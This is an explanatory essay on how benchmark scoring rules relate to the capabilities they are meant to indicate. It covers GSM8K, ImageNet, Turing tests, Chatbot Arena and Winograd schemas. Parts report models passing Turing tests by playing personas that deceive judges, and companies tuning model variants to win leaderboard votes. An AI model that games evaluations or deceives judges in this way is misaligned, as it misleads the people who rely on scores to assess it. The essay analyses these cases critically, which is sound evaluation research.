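# Benchmark scoring rules and the capabilities they are meant to indicate

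## What a benchmark's rules settle and what its score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked in a fixed way so that people can compare computer systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form to DARPA, the research agency of the US military, which had funded ambitious work on problems like translation and object recognition and then struggled to tell whether any of it had made progress. In the late 1980s the agency turned to narrow, concrete problems. It gave teams public data to build on and scored their systems on data the teams had not seen.

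Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. The scorer determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be an answer key, a test program, another model, or a person, as in the Turing test, where human judges try to tell a machine from a human by conversation. The scoring rules are everything the benchmark fixes in writing, and they settle which systems pass. But most people who look up a score want to know whether the system has a certain ability, such as common sense or skill at software work. No set of rules can settle whether a system has that ability, which is called the target capability.

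### The parts of a benchmark: GSM8K

GSM8K is a simple benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because language models still struggled with multi-step reasoning. Hired writers composed the problems, which take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find how many she sold altogether (72). About 7,500 of the problems are for training and 1,000 for testing.

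*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. The task is what the system has to do, which in GSM8K is to answer short word problems. The metric turns its answers into a score. GSM8K uses exact match, so if the correct answer is 72, an answer of 71 gets no credit. The phenomenon, the paper's term for the target capability, is what the task and metric together stand for, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the target capability. The term comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly.

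A complete set of scoring rules would cover the items, the test conditions, how answers are marked, how the marks are averaged and any pass mark. GSM8K has fixed items, a fixed answer key and a simple average (the percentage of problems solved), but it has no pass mark, and its test conditions vary with the tester. For example, Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because the models kept making arithmetic errors, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had models do their own arithmetic on the same problems.

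A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cobbe and colleagues reported how many problems a model solved with one guess and how many it solved at least once in a hundred guesses. They also had a model write a hundred solutions and a second model, the verifier, choose which one to submit. With a verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) slightly outscored a model of 175 billion that answered once. The form of the answer mattered too. When they trained the smaller model to give only the final number, without its working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. These figures are from 2021 and the models are long out of date, but the shifts are large enough to show that a GSM8K score is incomplete without its test conditions.

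### The chain from score to claim

Educational testers met the gap between score and claim long before computer scientists did. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats it as a matter of argument. On his account validity belongs to an interpretation or a use of the scores, and not to the test itself. Whoever wants to draw a conclusion from a score must write down the steps that lead to it and look for evidence on each one. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain his four steps for teachers of medicine: from a performance to a mark, from the marks to performance across the whole range of the test, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. Other writers cut the chain differently. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), for instance, uses a version with six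 steps. For AI benchmarks it helps to give the capability a step of its own:

1. The marking is right.
2. The result would hold on other items of the same kind.
3. Success on that kind of item reflects the target capability.
4. The capability shows when people put the system to use.

One of these four links fails in each of the following cases, starting with the Turing test. All four are somewhat weak even in GSM8K, which is a fairly good benchmark.

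Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key contains an error. In one of the three sample problems in the original paper, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a system that answers 14 gets the item wrong. Such errors seem to be rare. After a round of corrections, Cobbe and colleagues had contractors solve a sample of the problems again, and disagreements remained on 1.7% of the sample. Exact match can also give credit for flawed reasoning, which is harder to count because the answer key covers only the final number. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number this way.

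In ImageNet, a contest in which a program has to say what a photograph shows, the program made five guesses and scored if the official label was among them. This rule could wrongly reward a program or wrongly penalize it. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. One that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though all five guesses would be sensible for a dog sitting in a street. If enough items are misjudged like this, the result is a false pass (a success under the scoring rules by a system that lacks the target capability) or a false fail (a failure by a system that has it).

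Of the inferences drawn from a benchmark score, statisticians best understand the one from the test's items to other items of the same kind. A score is an average over the items in the test, but people want the average over all the items that could have been included. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the first to estimate the second: the test items are independent of the model, they are a random sample from a single population, and there are enough of them. With a thousand items, the last condition is of little concern, because if a system would solve 80% of such problems in the long run, the random choice of items typically moves its score by only a little over one percentage point.

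Independence is the weak point, and it fails outright under contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues point to significant drops in performance when testers replaced GSM8K's problems with new ones of a similar kind, and they consider contamination the likely cause. But such a drop can have another explanation. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Yet the ranking of the models stayed the same, and the gap was smaller for the more recent and more accurate ones. The researchers concluded that the new pictures differed subtly from the old, and that years of tuning to the old test were probably not to blame. The original scores therefore still supported claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model is right.

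Inferring reasoning ability from scores on school problems is a bigger step, and adding more problems won't justify it. Cobbe and colleagues offered GSM8K as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability", and they attributed its difficulty both to reading the question properly and to reasoning through the steps. A system might be good at one and poor at the other. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more reserved about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. This seems fair, because the items themselves provide most of the evidence for the narrower claim, while the broader one needs evidence from elsewhere.

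Whether a model suits a particular use is a separate question. Cook and Hatala remark that teachers who use medical simulators care about a student's work with patients and rarely about performance on the simulator itself. Similarly, GSM8K is limited as a guide for someone who wants a mathematics tutor, because it has no items that test whether a model can show a pupil where they went wrong.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of a bridge, in which one failing span can bring down the conclusion even if the others are sound. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that sound spans may still fail to meet. A benchmark result and a study of a deployed tool can each be correct but unconnected. Suppose one model does well on GSM8K, and a tutoring product built on another model, with a teacher checking its output, does well in a classroom trial. These results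 don't show that the first model's score has anything to do with the product's success.

### Broken rules, kept rules and missing rules

Most people associate misleading scores with cheating, which does happen. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to send its test server at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit was two a week, or about 48 in that time. Extra submissions help because a team can try many slightly different programs and keep whichever does best on the test pictures. The organisers said the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked it not to take part for 12 months. The team apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu dismissed its leader, Ren Wu, who later denied to AIwire (2015) that the team had broken any rules.

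Whatever one makes of the denial, the dispute was about a written limit, which the organisers could check by counting. A system can also defeat the purpose of a test without breaking any rule, as when it solves a GSM8K problem by flawed reasoning. Its mark is legitimate, so stricter enforcement would not help.

A benchmark's rules don't always cover how a model was trained. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by a rough extrapolation they called naive, that a model trained only on the official problems would need about ten quadrillion parameters to solve 80% of the GSM8K test. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion, and attributed this partly to synthetic training data. To make the data, the researchers showed a language model a school problem and asked for ten similar ones, each with a worked Python program. GSM8K's rules neither permit nor forbid this. It could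 be called teaching, since children also learn from worked examples, or drilling for a particular exam. The score is the same either way, and it doesn't show how far the model's skill extends beyond problems of this type.

Cases where a model follows the rules, or where no rule covers what it did, are harder to think about because the model hasn't broken a rule. Its behavior still changes how much evidence a pass provides of the capability the benchmark is meant to indicate.

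### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) / P(pass)

In a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of the systems that might take a test have the target capability. Systems with the capability have a 90% chance of passing, and systems without it have a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 systems, on average, 180 of the 200 with the capability pass, as do 80 of the 800 without it. Since 180 of the 260 systems that pass have the capability, a pass raises the probability that a system has it from 20% to about 69%.

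Now suppose that the items contain a shortcut, a regularity that yields right answers without the target capability, and that it raises the chance of passing without the capability to 60%. The same 180 capable systems pass, but so do 480 of the others, so only about 27% of the 660 systems that pass have the capability. The scoring rules haven't changed and a pass is still valid under them, but it is now weak evidence of the capability.

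How strongly a pass indicates the capability depends on the ratio between a strong system's chance of passing and a weak system's, which is nine to one in the first case and three to two in the second. A published score gives neither chance, and we can't infer how often a weak system would pass from how often a strong one does.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 50% instead of 20% would move to 90% after a pass without the shortcut and to 60% after a pass with it, so two people can agree about the test and still disagree about the system. Doctors face the same problem in screening. Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood test strongly linked to prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, partly because the result is often high in men without cancer, but it remains useful for following patients after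 diagnosis and treatment.

The same two chances define "necessary" and "sufficient" precisely. Passing is sufficient for the capability if no system without it ever passes, which would make the 10% in the example zero. A pass would then show that a system has the capability, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Passing is necessary if every system with the capability passes, which would make the 90% in the example 100%, and a fail would then rule the capability out. Passing is neither in the example, but a fail is still informative. Without the shortcut, 740 systems fail and only 20 of them have the capability, under 3%. With the shortcut, it is 20 out of 340, or about 6%. A test can therefore be quite good at showing that a system lacks an ability even when a pass is poor evidence that a system has it.

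It is easy to argue that anyone with a capability would pass a benchmark, and then to treat a pass as proof of the capability, which doesn't follow. Cobbe and colleagues wrote of GSM8K that "A bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem." If that is right, a system that fails lacks something that such a student has. But the sentence doesn't address how often someone without the capability would pass. Among children this is probably rare, since a child who can't follow a problem has few other ways to reach the right answer, but a model that has trained on thousands of similar problems may have many.

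## Tests scored by human judges

When a person scores a test, a system can pass by influencing that person's judgment, even if it lacks the target capability. The Turing test is the oldest example, and people often misremember its rules.

### Turing's game and its pass mark

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he believed was too meaningless to discuss, with one based on a three-person parlour game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

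That comparison is the closest his description of the game comes to a pass mark. He gave no time limit, number of interrogators or percentage. The familiar numbers come from later in the paper, where he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

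Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a separate prediction, not part of the criterion. It would also be an odd criterion, because an interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell machine from person fairly well. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) report in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that later writers nevertheless often set the threshold at interrogators being right between two-thirds and 70% of the time. Others set it at 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A machine that fooled 40% of interrogators would pass under the first threshold but fail under the second.

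Turing chose conversation because questions and answers can cover almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move. The imagined machine takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it would help the machine pass as human, since fast, faultless arithmetic would give it away. He also saw that a machine might think in a way very different from ours and fail the test because it imitated people badly. This didn't trouble him much, because the objection doesn't apply to a machine that plays the game well. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, accordingly reads the criterion as sufficient for intelligent behaviour but not necessary, and most of the later problems have been with sufficiency.

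### Characters that excuse bad answers

ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1965, kept a conversation going with very simple tricks. It gave replies tied to trigger words or repeated the user's sentence with the pronouns swapped. Weizenbaum hadn't meant it as a candidate for Turing's game and objected when people treated it as one.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby made such tricks harder to catch with PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient. When Colby's team gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. But paranoid patients often ignore a question or change the subject, so a program that does the same because it hasn't understood will look authentic. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of infantile autism that never replied and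 so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached. Shieber calls the trick "PARRY's finesse". The programmer picks a character for whom bad answers are normal, so the judge can't count them against the program.

The program PC Therapist won the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991 and billed as the first real Turing test. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's original test, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and required judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The judges were ten members of the public without special expertise in computers, recruited through a newspaper advertisement. They talked to six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and marked the point in the ranking where they thought the programs ended and the people began.

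On average, the judges ranked both people above all the programs, but five of the ten judges classified the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber notes that whimsy is a style, not a topic, and that a program that advertises whimsy can talk nonsense without seeming broken. At the press conference, he asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, then suggested repeating a question several times. The rule against trickery prohibited both. Shieber thought Weintraub thoroughly deserved the prize for finding the loophole.

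Three judges also made the opposite mistake, taking Cynthia Clay, a human who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about the subject. A judge in a Turing test has to rely on some idea of what people are like, and that idea can be wrong.

Shieber, who refereed in the room where Clay sat, objected more fundamentally that Turing's argument depends on the interrogator being free to ask about anything, so passing a restricted test lacks the significance Turing claimed. The restrictions were also hard to apply. Before the event, the referees debated which questions about Washington a person might naturally ask a stranger on a plane. They considered questions about crime natural, but questions about dogs odd, and questions about marmosets odd unless they concerned the zoo. The narrow topic also didn't make the task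 much simpler, because open conversation about one city still requires most of the understanding that conversation in general requires.

He compared the contest to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever gets highest. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next round, everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the organisers announce that the field has made no progress. Winning takes a good trick, and the science that would eventually lead to flight doesn't improve anyone's score in the meantime.

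The Loebner organisers later dropped the topic limits, but programs continued to play characters. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl who was stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for help.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 Eugene Goostman, a program presented as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, won a competition at the Royal Society in London. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that it was the first program to pass the Turing test. Each of the 30 judges held five pairs of five-minute conversations, with one person and one machine in each pair. Eugene fooled 33% of the judges, and the release gives the pass mark as fooling them "more than 30% of the time". That pass mark is derived from Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70%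 of the time, which he did not propose as a rule for passing.

That was ten judges out of thirty. With nine, Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and missed the mark. With so few judges, the program's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, so the result can't show whether it was really above 30%. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* records that the same program convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. By the announced rule, it narrowly failed in 2012 and narrowly passed in 2014, but the three results look more like slow improvement than a milestone.

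Vladimir Veselov, one of Eugene's creators, said the character could claim to know anything, but his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Being a boy from Ukraine writing in English would also excuse clumsy phrasing. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported critics' charge that the persona served to mask odd responses. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported an objection from one of the college's computer scientists. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* contrasted the 30% mark with the original game, in which the machine has to cause as many errors as a human player does.

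Kevin Warwick, who spoke for the event, said that earlier claims to have passed the test came from contests that set the questions or topics beforehand, whereas the conversations here were unrestricted. This answers Shieber's complaint about topics, but a persona can restrict a conversation even without a rule. A judge who believes that he may be talking to a child won't ask hard questions, or won't conclude much from a poor answer.

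### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Language models can hold a conversation on almost any subject. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used the simpler two-party version of the test, in which a judge talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and actual people 67%. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether the pass mark is 50% or the rate for actual people.

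A year later Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, put the judge in front of a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. This is harder for the machine because the judge can compare the two directly and knows that exactly one is human. A journal published the study, with a longer replication, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

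The first two experiments had 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The interrogator had to pick one witness as the human in every game, so a machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it. A win rate of 50% means that interrogators did no better than chance.

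The language models received one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news and the instructions that the human players had seen. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

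| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human in almost three out of four games. With the plain prompt, it lost most of its games and did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of interrogators. The persona prompt doubled the model's win rate without changing its knowledge or ability to reason, so those alone can't have decided the games.

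The interrogators' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like feelings, opinions and humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their choices were style, including typos, and the flow of the conversation. Some of the more accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. The interrogators who did best typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which is close to what Weintraub suggested in 1991. Few tried this, though, and those who did may have been better players anyway.

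Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at spotting it. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small sample, as they acknowledge. They used ELIZA as a safeguard, and interrogators reliably spotted it, so the interrogators were at least paying attention. Even so, among the Prolific participants, the two plain-prompt models, at 42% and 47%, were not significantly below chance either. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt avoids this problem because it scored significantly above 50% in both groups.

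Rahimov and colleagues criticize the 2024 study by arguing that a machine can't be more human than a human, so a score above 50% shows that the experiment was run badly. The argument doesn't work against that study, because the judges called real people human even more often than they did GPT-4. It has more force against the 73% score from a direct contest between a model and a person. But even that score needn't come from a mistake in the experiment. Interrogators have expectations about how a person chats online, and a model can match those expectations better than the particular undergraduate it is compared with.

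Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, and also of a model's ability to deceive. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the traits that helped models win the games aren't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. He adds that the models can appear human but seem less able to work out for themselves how to do it. The experimenters had worked that out for them by writing the character the models played.

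### Longer and stricter tests

Jones and Bergen ran their replication to see whether interrogators would do better with more than five minutes. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games of 15 minutes each. A typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time may have helped them against ELIZA, but it didn't help much against a language model with a persona.

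Other researchers have found conditions in which machines fail. Rahimov and colleagues tested a very small model, with about a billion parameters, in two set-ups. In the one that was easier for the model, a judge had a single two-minute chat. In the harder one, the judge first passed a quiz on the instructions, then had five minutes with a person and the model side by side, and the judge and the person both earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. Correct identifications rose from 44% in the easier set-up to 71% in the harder one when the model had a persona prompt, and from 68% to 93% when it did not.

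The experiment changed the time, the layout and the pay together, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Each condition also had only 29 to 41 judges. In the harder set-up with the persona prompt, 22 of 31 judges were right. One fewer correct judge would have lowered the rate to 68%, and this tiny model would have passed under the 70% reading of Turing. That seems to be stronger evidence against the 70% rule than for the model.

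Rahimov and colleagues also cite a test with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. The difference between this result and Jones and Bergen's can't be attributed to unlimited time alone, because the models, prompts and judges also differed. The 15-minute result suggests that extending the conversation isn't enough for judges to reliably identify a newer model with a good persona. A firm verdict would require testing such a model against expert judges with no time limit and money at stake, which nobody seems to have done.

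Wellyanto and colleagues restored the human impersonator, a part of Turing's game that nearly everyone drops. In their version the players know one another, and someone tries to pass as a particular friend. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages. When the system competed against a friend imitating the author, interrogators took the system for the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The design is more interesting than these numbers because it tests whether a machine imitates better than a person does, which was Turing's original question.

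### A machine that looks up its replies

Better judges might see through a persona, but an argument published by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 would apply even to perfect judges. There are only finitely many possible typed conversations of a limited length. Block imagines a team of programmers writing down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type first, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on until time runs out. The machine finds the conversation so far in this list and prints the stored reply.

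Such a machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, with any judge and on any topic. But it only looks up replies in a list, and the intelligence involved is that of the people who wrote the list. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Jones and Bergen's games illustrate why. In a typical five-minute conversation, the interrogator sent about four messages. If the interrogator had only 10,000 sensible messages to choose from each time, the list would need 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, replies for the fourth message alone. In the 15-minute games the interrogator sent about eleven messages, so the list would need 10⁴⁴ replies for the last one. The real figures would be far higher, because people can say more than 10,000 different things.

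Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who headed the first Loebner Prize committee, defended the Turing test by arguing that a judge who may ask anything can take the conversation beyond what stored replies or tricks could cover. In practice, then, only a system with very broad abilities would pass. This defence holds only if the judge's questions really are unrestricted. Shieber quotes Dennett's warning, from six years before the contest, that "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning" lead people to overestimate existing programs, yet Dennett's own committee went on to impose explicit restrictions.

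Block had foreseen the objection about size, and answered that his machine only has to be possible in principle. He is right if the claim is that being intelligent simply means being able to pass, because one imaginable counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. But people usually treat a test result as evidence, and a machine that nobody can build doesn't weaken that evidence. It will never take the test, so it doesn't raise the chance that a system without the capability will pass. Shieber notes that James Moor proposed in 1976 to treat the test as a way of gathering evidence for a machine's intelligence.

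On the evidential view, only programs that people can build are a concern. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, far too few to hold even the smaller list, so it must produce its replies in some other way. The experiments don't show to what extent this involves understanding, but they found that a persona can move the win rate by 18 to 37 points, which is a more practical reason for caution than Block's machine. Some researchers have looked for tests whose scoring doesn't depend on a judge's impressions, such as Winograd schemas, in which the system must resolve an ambiguous pronoun in a short sentence.

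### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, brought back human judgment on a much larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes it as the go-to leaderboard for ranking AI systems. Users talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and rate the replies by personal preference, according to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). They don't have to guess which one is human.

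The site turns these votes into ratings with a formula like the one that ranks chess players. If model A has rating R(A) and model B has rating R(B), the formula gives the chance that a voter prefers A as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%. The ratings therefore predict how often voters will prefer one model over another, but they don't show why. A voter who asks a question because they don't know the answer may have trouble noticing a mistake.

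Style is one of the reasons. In 2024 the operators estimated how much an answer's length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, influenced the votes, and they published rankings with these effects removed. Length had the largest influence, and several models changed rank. The correction is useful but rough, because it covers only the features it measures, so charm and flattery still affect the rankings. It may also remove some real quality, since longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needs.

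Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model's style can affect its rating. Meta announced that one of the models, Maverick, had a rating that put it second on the leaderboard. That rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the one people could download. Its answers tended to be long and chatty, with many emojis. When the leaderboard's operators tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They also released about 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers being judged, and revised their policies to prevent a repeat.

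*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later the same month and described a wider practice in which a few companies could privately test several variants of a model on the site and withdraw the scores they didn't want to publish. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants in the lead-up to Llama 4.

A company can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing only the highest rating, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose that each of 27 identical variants gets a rating with a random error of typically 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually remove this error. But if one variant is chattier and voters like that, choosing it fits the model to the voters, and its advantage will last. Jones and Bergen also picked their persona by trying out several, but they reported the search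 and measured the win rates afterwards on new participants.

The paper found a second advantage in access to the site's data, which lets a company train on the kinds of prompts that voters send and the answers they prefer. It estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. It also estimated that even limited additional data of this kind could bring relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate set of test prompts drawn from the same site. It concluded that companies were fitting their models to the Arena in particular, and that the rankings were an unreliable guide to general quality.

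The operators rejected much of this. They said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public for about a year, that any developer could use it, and that the paper contained factual errors. They also saw no sense in listing scores for models that the public couldn't use. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, who has no use for the rating of an abandoned variant. But to judge how much to trust the published rating, a reader needs to know how many other variants the company tried, and the operators could publish that number without listing the models.

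## Questions that can be answered without the ability

A test with an answer key doesn't depend on a judge's impressions, so a system can't raise its score by playing a character. But it may still reach the right answers in a way the question writers didn't foresee. The Winograd schema challenge is one of the best-documented cases, partly because two of its designers later helped write a frank account of how it failed.

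### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) complained that the Turing test rewards deception and lets a program evade questions with jokes and small talk. They wanted questions that ordinary adults find easy, that a program can't evade and that anyone can mark.

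In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," people take "it" to mean the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," they take "it" to mean the suitcase. The two sentences form a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972. In his pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence and because "they" advocated violence in the other.

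Neither sentence states that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, but a reader seems to need this fact to choose correctly. An object may fail to fit because it is too big or because the container is too small, and the last word shows which the writer means. Levesque and colleagues held that applying such background knowledge is what we informally call thinking.

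"The Winograd Schema Challenge" pairs its sentences to defeat simpler methods. A program that always picks the first noun, or the one nearest the pronoun, will give the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the program will average 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, it has to use the word that differs between the two sentences.

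The designers tried to choose that word to fit both nouns about equally well, since trophies and suitcases can both be big. They rejected the sentence "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." A program could solve it just by noticing that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They hoped this made the test "Google-proof", meaning that even a huge collection of English text would be little help.

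This reasoning works against statistics about single words or pairs of words, but it doesn't rule out longer patterns, such as the ways people usually write about things that don't fit. Levesque and colleagues saw no sensible explanation of how we answer except that we draw on background knowledge. That may well be true of people, but a machine might find the answer another way.

### From 58% to 90%

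Good Winograd schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour, and most researchers report scores on a collection of only 273 sentences. For the first round of a contest in July 2016, the organisers used 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, which were easier to find, and kept the schemas for the second round. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that six systems entered and none reached the second round. The best answered 58% of the questions correctly. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

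Nobody ran the contest again, but a little over three years later language models had raised the best score on the 273 sentences to 90.1%, against about 95% for people. A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is, so a simple way to use one is to replace "it" with each noun in turn and pick the more probable version. In 2018 a combination of 14 models scored 63.7% this way. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% after giving a model extra training on pronoun problems.

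The 90.1% came in November 2019 from a model trained on WinoGrande, a much larger set of about 44,000 similar items. WinoGrande's makers intended it as a harder successor and paid crowd workers to write the items. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how they then filtered them. A language model turned each item into a list of numbers, and many very simple classifiers predicted the answers from those numbers alone. The makers discarded items that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, since these probably contained a giveaway, and repeated the process. This left 12,282 items.

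Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They thought the designers' main mistake was to assume that a machine must use common sense to resolve the challenge's ambiguous pronouns because people do. Models trained on enormous amounts of text picked the right noun but still gave nonsensical answers elsewhere.

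The items also had flaws. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so word association gives the answer. The schemas also include little about what people know of one another's beliefs, or about crafts such as knitting, so even a system that solved them by reasoning would have shown common sense only in certain areas.

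Several people had predicted the outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that he would end up "spawning a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any progress on understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem with the right resources, which is roughly what Kocijan did. Others suggested requiring systems to explain their choices, but the designers left this out because they saw no clear way to mark an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues think the omission may have allowed systems to beat the challenge sooner, but that requiring explanations would only have shifted the problem to how to mark them.

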